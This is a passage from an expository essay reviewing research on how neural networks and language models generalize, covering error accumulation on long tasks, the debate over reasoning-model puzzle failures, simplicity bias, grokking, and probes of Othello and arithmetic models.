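When a network trained on strings of 200 symbols succeeds on strings of 500, it can't be looking up whole strings in a table and must be reusing steps that work at both lengths. This doesn't show that it runs the particular C-RASP program a theorist wrote down.

### Written steps, position labels and tools

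Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, measured how much difference written steps make. They gave models a dictionary that paired common five-letter words with whole numbers from −99 to 99, then a list of words, and asked for the sum of the values. The models didn't have to plan or remember facts. When they had to answer immediately, even the largest couldn't handle more than six words with 80% accuracy, and DeepSeek-V3 failed with four. DeepSeek-R1, a related model that writes out its reasoning first, handled more than 100. R1 also had extra training, so the writing may not account for the whole difference, but V3's failure with four words didn't mean that it couldn't add.

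Writing out intermediate steps doesn't always help models handle longer inputs. The LaMDA models in the 2022 experiments failed on longer inputs in much the same way after the researchers trained them to write such steps. *The Role of Sparsity for Length Generalization in Transformers* (2025) combined written steps for parity with position coupling, which gives related tokens the same position label. A network that writes the running parity after each bit needs only the previous result and the next bit, and a shared label helps it find that bit. The researchers trained the networks on strings of 10 to 40 bits and tested them on strings of up to 200. Replacing the coupling with other ways of handling positions made performance on longer strings significantly worse.

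This supports the idea that finding the right token was a large part of the difficulty. But a label that pairs related tokens also contains some knowledge of the task, as do the position codes in the hand-set AdderBoard networks. If a designer supplies the pairing, the network's success is evidence only that it learned the rest of the task.

*To Infinity and Beyond* (2025) studied transformers and recurrent networks that can use tools such as an external memory. One task was the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the solver moves a stack of disks of different sizes from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. After training on puzzles with up to eight disks, Mamba, a recurrent network, got at least 99.75% of the tokens right on puzzles with 12, but whether it got whole puzzles right varied between training runs. A solution for n disks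 takes at least 2^n − 1 moves, which is 4,095 for 12 disks, so even a very low error rate can spoil most solutions.

### How small errors add up

Suppose that a child gets each column of a sum right 99% of the time, that her mistakes are independent of one another, and that she never notices them. Her chance of getting 100 columns right is 0.99 multiplied by itself 100 times, which is about 37%. In general, if p is the accuracy per step, the chance of completing t steps is p^t, and the number of steps she can complete with probability s is

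H = ln(s) / ln(p).

| Accuracy per step | Chance of completing 100 steps | Chance of completing 1,000 steps | Steps completed half the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 37% | 0.004% | 69 |
| 99.9% | 90% | 37% | 693 |
| 99.99% | 99% | 90% | 6,931 |

A child can know how to add and still usually get 100-digit sums wrong. In Chomsky's terms, these errors are failures of performance, not competence.

Sinha and colleagues found the same sensitivity in commercial models that reason before answering. At 80% accuracy, GPT-5 could sum 2,176 dictionary values in one answer, Claude 4 Sonnet 432, Grok 4 384 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. If errors were independent, GPT-5 would need an accuracy of about 99.99% per value and Gemini 2.5 Pro about 99.8%. A difference of less than 0.2 percentage points per value would then make GPT-5's limit 18 times as long as Gemini 2.5 Pro's.

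Errors aren't independent, though. In another experiment, Sinha and colleagues gave the models one word per turn and asked for the running total without any written reasoning. Nearly all the models were almost perfect on the first turn, but even the best, Qwen3 with 32 billion weights, had made a mistake in more than half of the trials by turn 15. Accuracy on individual turns fell as the task went on. To find out why, the researchers replaced the models' earlier answers with their own. Even when all the replacements were correct, most of the smaller models did worse on turn 100 than on turn 1, while models with more than 200 billion weights stayed nearly perfect. Both the smaller and the larger models made more new mistakes when more of the inserted answers were wrong.

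A model trained to continue text may well follow a record full of mistakes with another mistake. Qwen3 models that reasoned before each answer didn't show this effect, even when every earlier answer was wrong.

Raju and Netrapalli also reject the assumption of independent errors, because the formula p^t fits their data badly. They propose that a model's attention is always slightly off, that the resulting noise builds up over the context, and that the model makes a mistake when the noise crosses a threshold. Their formula for the accuracy a on a task of length c is

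a = γ(q/2, q/(2rc²)) / Γ(q/2)

where Γ is the gamma function and γ its incomplete version. The number r measures the noise, and q is roughly the number of different ways in which the model might plausibly go wrong. If q is 2, the formula simplifies to

a = 1 − e^(−1/(rc²)).

The table compares this with independent errors, with both set to give 50% accuracy at length 100.

| Length | Independent errors | Accumulating noise (q = 2) |
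|---|---|---|
| 25 | 84% | over 99.9% |
| 50 | 71% | 94% |
| 100 | 50% | 50% |
| 200 | 25% | 16% |
| 400 | 6% | 4% |

When noise accumulates, accuracy stays near 100% for a while and then drops quickly. Nothing in the system changes at that point, although an observer might mistake the drop for a sudden loss of ability.

Raju and Netrapalli tested the formula on eight tasks and three models (Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1), using 200,000 prompts. The tasks included multiplication by 7,869 and the list puzzle that Dziri's team had used, this time with the algorithm in the prompt. The formula fit well in almost every case.

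The formula failed completely for Gemini 2.5 Pro on ordinary addition, where accuracy varied erratically with length. Raju and Netrapalli suspect that the model uses different algorithms for different lengths. When they made it split the numbers into lists of digits and follow a fixed procedure, its accuracy matched the formula. If they are right, looking for a single addition algorithm in this model is a mistake, but the evidence is only behavioural.

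A good fit doesn't establish that noise in attention is the cause, since many processes could produce a curve that starts flat and then falls. Raju and Netrapalli say that a version in which noise grows more slowly fits about as well, and that they chose theirs because its value of q is easier to interpret. They also tried to reduce the noise by having Gemini 2.5 Flash rewrite numbers as polynomials before multiplying, so that 7,869 became 7x³ + 8x² + 6x + 9 and each digit had its own label. With this prompt, Flash did better than the stronger Pro model did with an ordinary one. The labels could explain this by making it easier to attend to the right digits, but the prompt also prescribed a method, which may have helped in itself.

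### The dispute over puzzles

In June 2025, *The Illusion of Thinking*, by Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple, started a public argument about how to interpret such failures. They tested models that reason before answering, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, on four puzzles of adjustable size.

| Puzzle | Task | Moves in the shortest solution |
|---|---|---|
| Tower of Hanoi | Move n disks to another peg | 2^n − 1 |
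| Checker Jumping | Swap n red and n blue checkers in a row with one gap | (n + 1)² − 1 |
| River Crossing | Ferry n actors and their n agents across a river, never leaving an actor with someone else's agent unless the actor's own agent is there | 11 for n = 3 |
| Blocks World | Restack n blocks in a new order | Roughly proportional to n |

The models had 25 attempts at each size and could write up to 64,000 tokens per attempt. On small puzzles, models without written reasoning did as well or better. Reasoning helped with medium sizes, but beyond some size every model's accuracy fell to nearly zero. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was almost perfect on the Tower of Hanoi with five disks and began to fail at eight. As the puzzles approached the size where the models failed, the models wrote less reasoning. Putting the algorithm for the Tower of Hanoi or Checker Jumping in the prompt made no real difference.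 Shojaee and colleagues concluded that the models hadn't developed general problem-solving abilities.

*The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), a comment written largely by the model Claude Opus, objected that some of the puzzles were impossible. When the boat holds three people, River Crossing has no solution for six or more pairs, yet the models received zero for not finding one. Shojaee and colleagues have since dropped those sizes. They point out that models already failed with three pairs, typically by making an illegal move around the fourth of 11 moves.

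Lawsen also blamed the output limit for failures. At about ten tokens per move, a 15-disk solution takes about 330,000 tokens, and one model stopped partway, saying it wanted to avoid making the answer too long. The limit can't explain most of the failures, because an eight-disk solution needs only about 2,550 tokens, and Lawsen concedes that the models failed well before they reached the limit. In their revised paper, Shojaee and colleagues removed puzzles with more than 12 disks and added that the first wrong move in a ten-disk puzzle usually comes at about move 100 of 1,023. A model that only cut its answer short would have made correct moves until it stopped.

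Lawsen then asked several models for a program that would print the solution for 15 disks. Nearly all the programs worked, and each took fewer than 5,000 tokens, though there were too few trials for firm statistics. So the models could state a correct general procedure. But the program is a standard exercise, and Shojaee and colleagues think it was probably in the training data, so a model could have recited it. A model that can recite the procedure may also be unable to carry it out.

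Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, reran two of the puzzles with Gemini 2.5 Pro. They asked for only a few Tower of Hanoi moves at a time so that output length would not be a constraint, but the model still had difficulty at about eight disks. When two copies of the model took turns, they had difficulty with as few as four disks, often cycling back and forth through legal moves.

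On River Crossing, the model could solve puzzles with 100 pairs and a boat for four, which take up to 200 moves. The hardest cases were four or five pairs with a boat for three. Puzzle size and number of moves are therefore unreliable measures of difficulty. A puzzle with a short solution can be harder than one whose long solution repeats an easy pattern, if the solver has to find the only safe move at several points.

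Raju and Netrapalli gave models ten disks with shuffled labels and a rule for choosing which disk to move, so the models didn't have to search for a solution. For move 12, the model writes 12 in binary, as 1100. The last 1 is third from the right, so the model moves the third-smallest disk. Accuracy still fell as the number of moves increased, following the curve their formula predicts. This shows that models can fail on long solutions even when they only have to work out each next step. Shojaee and colleagues had found much the same when they supplied the algorithm, so part of the dispute is whether careful execution counts as reasoning.

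One of the Apple results is harder to explain by noise alone. Claude 3.7 Sonnet made more than 100 correct moves with ten disks but sometimes went wrong before move 50 with 12. The standard method begins a 12-disk puzzle by moving the top ten disks to the third peg, so its first 1,023 moves are the solution to the ten-disk puzzle. A system that followed this method with accumulating errors should go wrong at about the same point in both puzzles. Unless these were unlucky runs, the model was doing something different with 12 disks, as Gemini 2.5 Pro may do with sums of different lengths.

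### Newer models

Later tests have mostly changed the problem size at which models fail. *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025) again put the limit for Claude 3.7 and DeepSeek V3.1 at seven or eight disks. In *BeyondBench* (2025), most open models did well with three to five disks and failed completely with six or more, while GPT-5 scored about 72% on the hardest set of tasks. *BeyondBench* interprets such steep drops as a sign that models lack systematic ways to track a problem's state.

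The steepness of the drop is weak evidence for this, because each extra disk doubles the number of moves. A solver with 99% accuracy per move and independent errors would succeed 73% of the time with five disks, 28% with seven and 0.6% with nine. Its success rate would fall steeply as disks were added, even though its accuracy per move stayed the same.

*Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (2026) compared newer models on nine puzzles at increasing levels of difficulty. GPT-5 Pro was reliable up to level five or six on most of them, and Gemini 3 Pro Preview did almost as well. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Kimi K2 Thinking typically failed between levels one and three on the harder kinds of puzzle. The models got furthest on the Tower of Hanoi, which repeats one pattern, and failed earlier on Checker Jumping and on puzzles with many constraints.

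A system built from language models can go much further. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) describes one that solved the Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves, without an error. If errors were independent, a solver would need an error rate below about one in 1.5 million per move to have an even chance of doing this. The number of steps alone therefore doesn't prevent success if a system keeps errors from accumulating. But the system includes a program that organizes the calls to the model, so the result doesn't show that a single network could do the same in one long answer.

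### Telling the causes of failure apart

A model that fails on long inputs may lack a general procedure, make too many mistakes in carrying one out, or run out of room for its reasoning or its answer. Extra room is the easiest remedy to test. DeepSeek's models could handle fewer than four additions without writing out their reasoning and more than 100 when they could write it out, so a lack of room caused at least part of the original failure. Gemini 2.5 Pro still failed at the Tower of Hanoi when it had to produce only a few moves at a time, so a lack of room for the answer can't fully explain those failures.

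Repeating a test without random sampling can rule out only one kind of noise. Random sampling will occasionally produce a bad token in an answer thousands of tokens long. Shojaee and colleagues made DeepSeek-R1 always choose its most likely token, and it failed at about the same problem sizes, or even earlier, which rules out unlucky picks as the main cause. The failures could still come from the noise that Raju and Netrapalli propose, which arises from the way the network processes a particular input and would be the same every time.

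As with Evans's miniature language, which inputs a system gets wrong is often more informative than how many. Mistakes that occur only when a carry has to travel far suggest a missing rule, while mistakes that are scattered over all kinds of columns and become more common with length are consistent with a correct procedure carried out imperfectly.

Where the failures begin also matters. A parity string of 22 bits takes only one more step than a string of 21, so accumulating errors would barely lower the accuracy. If a network is nearly perfect at 21 bits, the longest length in its training, and much worse just beyond it, what it learned is probably tied to the training range. A gradual decline that starts elsewhere fits accumulating errors better. Researchers can make this comparison for networks they trained themselves, but not for Claude or GPT-5, because nobody outside the companies knows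 how many solved puzzles of each size were in the training data.

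## Whether training favours simple solutions

The LaMDA models were large enough to represent the general parity rule, but they learned a solution that failed on longer strings. The number of weights limits which solutions a network can represent, but doesn't determine which one it learns.

Suppose someone trains a model with 8 billion weights on a million ten-digit sums. The answers contain 35 million bits, and at 3.6 bits per weight the model can store about 800 times as much. It could memorize them all and give arbitrary answers to every other sum. Tests on new sums can rule this out, but the model also has room for a heuristic with a long list of exceptions, or for a different method for each length of number. To conclude that it uses one compact procedure, we must also assume that training tends to find simple functions before, or instead of, complex ones that fit the data equally well.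 Researchers call this tendency simplicity bias.

Reizinger and colleagues showed that a model's loss doesn't determine how it handles ungrammatical prompts. They note that the training loss doesn't determine how it handles ordinary new examples either, because many settings of the weights fit the training data perfectly but differ on such examples.

### Networks with random weights

In *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018) studied a network with seven input bits, one output bit and two hidden layers of 40 neurons. There are 128 possible inputs, so there are 2^128 (about 3 × 10^38) possible functions, and the network can compute nearly all of them. The researchers set the weights at random, recorded the 128 outputs, and repeated this up to 10 billion times. If every function had been equally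 likely, they would almost certainly never have seen the same one twice.

Some functions came up repeatedly. The most common appeared about once in 89 samples, and the function ranked r-th had a probability of about 1/(89r). If this pattern holds down to the rarest function, the probabilities span about 39 orders of magnitude. Ten billion samples can cover only about the top eight of these orders, and the rest is extrapolation.

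To measure complexity, they wrote each function's 128 outputs as a string and calculated its Lempel-Ziv complexity, which counts how many new patterns appear as one reads along the string. A string of zeros scores very low and a series of coin tosses very high. All the common functions had low complexity, as a theorem about such random choices had led the researchers to expect:

P(f) ≤ 2^(−aK(f) + b)

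P(f) is the probability of the function f, K(f) is its estimated complexity, and a and b are constants that don't depend on f. The theorem proves that any functions a network favours must be simple, but not that it favours any. Other measures of complexity, such as the size of the smallest logical formula for the function, also correlated with probability.

Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025), in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, explain why it matters how steeply the probability falls. If a network trains on 64 of the 128 inputs, about 2 × 10^19 functions fit the training data perfectly. A learner picking one at random would do no better than guessing on the other 64 inputs. The number of functions also roughly doubles with each extra bit of complexity, so complex functions vastly outnumber simple ones. A network can offset this only if a function's probability halves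 with each extra bit. In the usual kind of network it does, so a random network is about as likely to compute a simple function as a complex one.

A slightly weaker bias isn't enough. Suppose the probability of a function were proportional to 2^(−0.8K). Each function with a complexity of 20 bits would then be 2^64 times as likely as each one with a complexity of 100 bits. But there are 2^80 times as many 100-bit functions, so a random network would still be 65,536 times as likely to compute one of them as to compute a 20-bit function.

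To test whether the bias causes good generalization, Mingard and colleagues varied its strength. In networks whose neurons apply the tanh function to their total input, drawing the initial weights from a wider range weakens the bias. When the spread was eight times the usual size, the simplest functions were still about 10^25 times as likely as the average function. But after training, the network with the wider spread usually computed something more complex than the target, and it made many more mistakes on simple targets than the network with the usual spread. Both did badly on very complex targets. Networks that classified handwritten digits and photographs also generalized worse with a wider spread, although these were too large for the researchers to repeat the full analysis.

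Training a network seems to give similar results to sampling its weights at random. Mingard and colleagues predicted the outcome of training by combining the bias towards simple functions with (1 − ε)^m, the chance that a function with error rate ε gets all m training examples right. A function that is wrong on 10% of inputs has about a 1 in 850 chance of getting all 64 of 64 examples right. The predictions matched the main trends in trained networks. On this account, most wrong functions fail to fit the training data, and the bias affects which of the remaining functions training is likely to find.

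These experiments measure the complexity of the function a network computes, not of the mechanism that computes it. The network in the 2018 study has about 2,000 weights, and a table of all its answers takes 128 bits, so even a very regular function could come from a table stored in the network. Simplicity bias makes regular behaviour more likely, but inferring internal structure from that behaviour still requires comparing the network's size with the table's or examining the network's internals.

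### Transformers and single changes

For transformers, researchers often measure simplicity by sensitivity, the probability that changing one random bit of a random input changes the output. For 40-bit strings, the sensitivity is 1 for parity, 1/40 for a function that reports the first bit, and about 1/2 for a typical random function.

*Simplicity Bias in Transformers and their Ability to Learn Sparse Boolean Functions* (Bhattamishra, Patel and colleagues, 2022) compared transformers with LSTMs, a kind of recurrent network. When the researchers drew the weights uniformly from a wide range, transformers computed functions of very low sensitivity much more often than LSTMs did. With the random weights normally used to start training, both had low sensitivity, though transformers' was lower. The researchers then trained both on 1,000 strings with random labels. Sensitivity rose in both during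 training, but among models that memorized every label, transformers still computed less sensitive functions than LSTMs.

A transformer can compute parity with suitable weights. Hahn and Rofin (2024), in *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?*, explain why training rarely finds them. They consider a random, arbitrarily small change to the weights of a transformer whose outputs are 1 and −1. If the network is wide enough for its number of layers, the average squared change in its output on very long inputs is at least roughly

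s/n

where n is the length of the input and s is the average number of bits that would each change the output. For parity s/n is 1 at every length, so the slightest change to the weights ruins the function. For a majority vote s grows only with √n, so the limit shrinks towards zero and the theorem predicts no such fragility. Training moves the weights in small steps and is unlikely to reach such an isolated solution. The difficulty disappears if the transformer can write down intermediate results. *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration* (2025) mentions a study that extended the idea beyond strings of bits and again found that less sensitive functions tolerate changes to the weights better.

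Such theorems concern very long inputs and can be misleading about ordinary ones. *Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions* (2026) proves that a transformer with random weights will, once inputs are long enough, have some input where flipping any single bit leaves the output unchanged. This implies that transformers can hardly learn to report the first bit of a string, because flipping that bit always changes the correct answer. In experiments at practical lengths, however, they learn it easily.

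### Random labels and other activation functions

In 2017 Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues trained neural networks on a standard collection of 50,000 photographs in ten categories, with the true labels replaced by random ones. The networks learned all the random labels, and according to Valle Pérez and colleagues this took not much longer than learning the true ones. The networks did no better than chance on new photographs. The random labels contain about 166,000 bits, which is well within the capacity of a network with more than a million weights.

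So networks generalize even though they are able to memorize. This is compatible with simplicity bias, because the bias affects the outcome only if some simple function fits the data, and no simple function fits random labels. Bhattamishra and colleagues also found that models learned the true labels of a set of film reviews in only a few passes, but took much longer to learn random ones.

Damien Teney and colleagues raised a more direct objection in 2024. They examined untrained networks and concluded that simplicity bias depends on components such as the activation function ReLU, and isn't a property of neural networks in general. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. With other components, they could build networks that favoured functions of almost any complexity. In 2025 they used an automatic search to find activation functions for particular tasks.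 For some kinds of task, including predictions from tables of data, it found ones that had a weaker simplicity bias and worked better than ReLU.

These results fit those of Mingard and colleagues, who could vary the bias towards simplicity with tanh activations but hardly at all with ReLU. The premise that training favours simple solutions is therefore a claim about the designs people use, and it needs checking for each design. Teney's team found that transformers inherit their components' tendencies, which usually favour simplicity.

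### Grokking

In 2022 Alethea Power and colleagues trained small transformers on arithmetic modulo a prime number, in which numbers wrap around like the hours on a clock. (Modulo 12, 9 + 7 is 4.) Each number was an arbitrary symbol to the network, so nothing in the input indicated that 5 comes between 4 and 6. In one experiment on division modulo 97, the network trained on half of all possible problems. It got nearly all of these right within 1,000 training steps but needed almost a million steps to do equally well on the other half. Power's team called this delayed generalization "grokking".

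Goldstein and Levinstein describe a similar change in networks that add as a shift from memorization to systematic reasoning. We can say more exactly what such a network does, because Neel Nanda and colleagues worked out the algorithm in 2023. They trained a one-layer transformer on 30% of the 12,769 sums modulo 113. To add a and b, the network does roughly the following for each of a few whole numbers k:

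1. It converts a and b into the sines and cosines of the angles 2πka/113 and 2πkb/113.
2. It combines these to get the sine and cosine of the angle for a + b, using identities such as cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y.
3. For each possible answer c, it calculates cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113), which is 1 if c is correct.

It then adds up the results for the different values of k and chooses the answer with the highest total. One value of k isn't enough to separate the answers clearly. With k = 1, the correct answer scores 1 and its neighbours score 0.998. With the five values 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52, weighted equally, the correct answer scores 5 and its neighbours score about −2.

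Nanda's team found these waves in the weights and activations. Performance collapsed when they removed the waves that the algorithm uses, but removing the others did no harm. This supports even the fourth conclusion, that the system runs one particular algorithm. The argument from size adds no support here, because the network could have stored the full table of sums. The table takes about 87,000 bits, and at 3.6 bits per weight, the network's more than 200,000 weights could hold about eight times that amount.

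The inspection also showed that the change was less sudden than the network's answers suggested. The network memorized the training sums in the first 1,400 passes through the data. Over the next 8,000, it gradually built up the trigonometric algorithm, but its answers to new sums remained poor. It then lost the memorized answers, and its accuracy on new sums rose sharply. Someone who tested only its answers would have found no sign of the algorithm for most of the time it was developing.

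The usual explanation is that the general solution needs smaller weights. Developers often use weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step, so weights stay large only if they reduce the loss enough to offset the shrinking. Each memorized sum adds to the total size of the weights, but the trigonometric algorithm needs the same total however many sums there are. The network memorizes faster than it learns the algorithm, but with enough examples memorizing requires larger weights, so weight decay gradually moves the network towards the algorithm.

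Vikrant Varma and colleagues tested this explanation in 2023. It implies that there is a critical number of training examples below which memorizing is more efficient than the general solution. A network that has already found the general solution should therefore lose it if training continues on a much smaller set, and this happened in their experiments. Weight decay can't be the whole explanation, though. Power's team found that it more than halved the data needed, but that networks could also generalize without it.

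The definition of simplicity bias combines finding the simple solution before the complex one with finding it instead of the complex one. In grokking, the network ended with the simple solution but found the complex one first. Bhattamishra and colleagues observed the opposite order when they trained transformers to report the parity of four particular bits in a 40-bit string, with up to 20% of the training labels wrong. The networks first learned the rule and disagreed with the false labels, and some began to memorize those labels only after much more training. What a network has learned can therefore depend on when training stops, and a developer who sees only the training score may not know which stage the network has reached.

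### Simple but wrong

A simple function that fits the training data may not be the one the developer wanted. In 2020 Harshay Shah and colleagues trained a network to classify images that each had a handwritten 0 or 1 above a photograph of a car or a truck. In training, each digit always appeared with the same type of vehicle, so the network could have used either, but it used only the digit. When the researchers shuffled the digits, accuracy fell to about 50%, the level of guessing, although the photographs still contained the answer.

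Tom McCoy and colleagues had reported something similar for language in 2019. They tested models, including BERT, that had learned to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The models did well on the standard test, but they tended to judge that "The doctor was paid by the actor" implies "The doctor paid the actor", apparently because the first sentence contains every word of the second. This heuristic was usually right in the training data. The models did much better when McCoy's team added counterexamples to that data, so they were capable of learning something closer to the real relation.

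Like Weizenbaum's program, a model that only checks for shared words doesn't need to track who paid whom. Simplicity bias can therefore count against the third conclusion, that states track variables of the domain, when a simpler method predicts the answers almost as well. *A too-good-to-be-true prior to reduce shortcut reliance* argues that simple solutions to problems as hard as vision are likely to be shortcuts. It recommends training a small network first, because if that network does well on a task that should be hard, the data probably contain a shortcut.

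Errors in the training data can also make a wrong rule the best predictor of that data. In *Trapped by simplicity*, Peters, Deng and colleagues (2026) trained transformers on strings in which they had randomly flipped some bits after computing the correct labels. One rule was to answer "yes" if at least two of four particular bits are 1. If 32% of the bits flip, the best guess is "yes" unless all four bits are 0 in the noisy string. A network that learns this predicts the noisy data as well as possible but is wrong on a quarter of clean inputs, those in which exactly one of the four bits is 1.

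In tests on 3,200 random rules, transformers came close to the best possible score on noisy data but often failed on clean data. The failures were worse when the best rule for the noisy data was much less sensitive than the true one. To isolate the effect of simplicity, Peters and colleagues built a case in which the true rule and a less sensitive one predicted the noisy data almost equally well. Transformers learned the less sensitive rule. They learned the true one when the researchers rewarded sensitivity during training, but only if the reward was about the right size.

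Peters and colleagues suggest that language models may have similar trouble learning arithmetic from text that contains errors. This is speculative, because the effect requires a high rate of errors and the rules they used were artificial.

### Which functions are simple for which network

Bhattamishra and colleagues' experiments with 40-bit strings show how much the answer depends on the network.

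| | Parity of all 40 bits | Parity of four particular bits |
|---|---|---|
| Transformers | Have difficulty even fitting the training data | Generalize well |
| LSTMs | Generalize well | Fit the training data but only guess on new strings |

In most programming languages, parity over all 40 bits has a shorter description than parity over only four of them, because the second description must also specify which four bits matter. There are 91,390 possibilities, so this takes about 16 bits. Transformers nevertheless learn the four-bit rule, because its output is much less sensitive to changes in individual input bits. A function with low sensitivity also has low Kolmogorov complexity, but the reverse doesn't always hold, and parity over all the bits is the standard exception.

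Transformers also do not find the shortest description as soon as the data determine it. Someone who knew that the answer was the parity of four bits could almost certainly identify which four from 30 examples, since each example rules out about half of the wrong candidates. In Bhattamishra and colleagues' experiments, transformers learned the rule from as few as 2,500 examples, but with 1,000 they memorized the training data in every run. Finding the rule would have saved nearly all of the 1,000 bits needed to store the labels. Training has to reach a solution by small improvements, and knowing three of the four bits does not help to predict the parity of all four.

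Modular addition also shows why inferring a mechanism from simplicity is risky. To add two numbers modulo 113, a programmer would add them and subtract 113 if the total reached 113 or more. The network instead used sines and cosines, which suit a system that multiplies and adds lists of numbers, though few people would consider them the simple method. Someone who inferred from the network's success that it must use the shortest procedure would have correctly expected a compact procedure but misidentified it.

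### From small networks to language models

Most of these experiments used small networks and artificial tasks, and some of the results don't hold on slightly more realistic ones. Bhattamishra and colleagues found no consistent advantage for transformers on strings of varying length. Transformers trained to classify film reviews also didn't reliably learn less sensitive functions than LSTMs. The researchers don't claim that simplicity bias explains why transformers work well in practice. They suggest that the ability to connect distant words and efficient training may matter more. Mingard and colleagues likewise suspect that much recent progress in models such as GPT-4 comes from other tendencies that arise during training.

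Language models are also trained under different conditions from the networks that grokked. Those networks were trained on the same few thousand examples thousands of times and could memorize them all. A language model is trained on most passages only once or a few times and can memorize very little of its training text, so its limited capacity favours learning recurring patterns even without any bias towards simplicity.

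This pressure is weak for any one small task. A model might keep a table of three-digit sums indefinitely if the sums recur in its training text, because the table is so small. Hardly any ten-digit sums recur, so only a general method would help with those. If Varma's account of small networks also applies to large ones, we should expect models to learn general procedures mainly for tasks with many different examples in the training text, and to memorize answers where the text repeats a few examples.

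## What was found inside models that generalized

A network's size, training and score on new inputs all give reasons to expect certain structures inside it. Researchers have checked such expectations in some networks by examining the activations or by giving the networks harder tests than the original ones. This is easiest when they know in advance which variables matter, so many studies use board games, street maps and planets instead of ordinary text.

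### Probes and interventions

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to read a variable from a network's activations. To look for carries in a network that adds, they would run the network on thousands of sums, label each set of activations by whether the sum required a carry, train the probe on some of them and test it on the rest. A linear probe can only take a weighted sum of the activations. A nonlinear probe is itself a small neural network, so it can find information stored in more complicated ways, but it may also compute the carry itself from traces of the digits. Researchers therefore run the same probe on an untrained network for comparison.

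Even a very accurate probe shows only that the information is present. Yetman counts a state as a representation if the system also uses that information, so that the state plays a causal part in behaviour that survives small changes in circumstances. Researchers test this with interventions, changing the activations while the network runs. If flipping the supposed carry raises the next digit of the answer by one, the network is using that state as a carry.

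Beckmann and Queloz describe an experiment on Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model, in which researchers found a pattern of activity that responded to pictures of the Golden Gate Bridge and to descriptions of it in several languages. The pattern was strongest only when the input concerned that bridge. When the researchers fixed this activity at ten times its normal maximum and asked the model about its physical form, it answered that it was the bridge. The pattern clearly affects the output in a way that fits its apparent meaning, but because the forced value was so far above normal, the experiment gives less information about what the pattern does in everyday use.

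### A network trained on Othello

In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8 × 8 board. Each move must trap at least one line of the opponent's discs between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour. Whether a move is legal therefore depends on the colours of the discs along certain lines, and those colours depend on the earlier moves.

In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained an eight-layer transformer on 20 million Othello games made up of random legal moves. The network was given only the list of squares played in each game, without the rules or a picture of the board. In new games, its most probable next move was legal 99.99% of the time, compared with about 7% before training. They also trained a network on data that excluded every game opening on C5, one of the four possible first moves, which removed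 a quarter of the game tree. Its most probable move was still legal 99.98% of the time.

A transformer of this shape has about 25 million weights. At 3.6 bits per weight, it could store about 4.5 bits for each training game, which is hardly enough to record two moves. So the network can't be a table of games. Li and colleagues point out that different lists of moves can lead to the same board, so some test boards may have appeared in training even though the lists were new.

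To find out whether the network kept track of the board, they trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. A probe that always answered "empty" would be wrong for 47% of squares. The table gives the lowest error rate across layers. It includes a network that was trained on about 140,000 championship games and whose most probable move was legal about 95% of the time.

| Network | Linear probe | Nonlinear probe |
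|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 26.7% | 25.4% |
| Trained on championship games | 23.6% | 9.4% |
| Trained on random games | 20.4% | 1.7% |

The linear probe's poor results depended on what it was trained to predict. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) found a linear representation in the same network by labelling each disc according to whether it belongs to the player about to move. A disc is black if it belongs to the player about to move and that player is black, or if it belongs to the opponent and the player about to move is white. A weighted sum can't combine two yes-or-no facts in this way, so a linear probe can fail to find a disc's colour even if the network keeps a simple record of whose disc it is.

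Li and colleagues then intervened in 1,000 positions. In each, they chose a square, adjusted the network's activations until the probe's output for that square changed, and let the network continue. They compared its top moves with the legal moves on the altered board, counting missing and extra moves as errors. The intervention reduced errors from 2.68 per position to 0.12. In another 1,000 positions, which no legal game could reach, errors fell from 2.59 to 0.06. The network can't have learned which moves to make in those positions from examples, so this is strong evidence for the third conclusion, that its states track variables of the domain.

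The researchers had to alter several layers in succession to get these results. In one example, they changed a disc in one layer and the next layer changed it back. A transformer can still access the list of moves, so it can recompute the board.

The finding holds across several model designs. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models on Othello, including GPT-2, Llama 2 and Qwen2.5. They matched the models' internal features to the board with up to 99% accuracy, without labelled examples, and found the features very similar across models.

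*Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) cites a 2024 finding by other researchers that the Othello network works out the state of the board using many separate heuristics. One heuristic might cover a single line of squares, for example by changing the disc on B4 when someone has just played A4 and there is a matching disc on C4. Hundreds of these rules could keep an accurate record of the board without any general procedure for flipping discs. It would therefore have been correct to infer from the legal moves that the network tracks the board, but probably wrong to infer that it applies the rule in the rule book.

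### How language models do arithmetic

Nikankin and colleagues studied how four models trained on ordinary text answer short arithmetic questions such as "226 − 68 =". The models were two versions of Llama 3 (8 and 70 billion weights), Pythia (6.9 billion), and GPT-J. Llama 3 treats each whole number up to 1,000 as a single token, and a lookup table of the answers in this range would easily fit in its weights.

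To find which parts of the model mattered, the researchers ran it on one question and replaced a single component's output with what that component had produced for another question, such as "21 + 17 =". A component was important if this shifted the model's answer towards the second question's answer. A few attention components copied information about the numbers and the operation to the end of the prompt, where neurons in the middle and later layers produced the answer. When the activations of all the other components were replaced with their averages, the model kept 96% of its performance by the researchers' measure. About 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5%, were enough to get the answers right.

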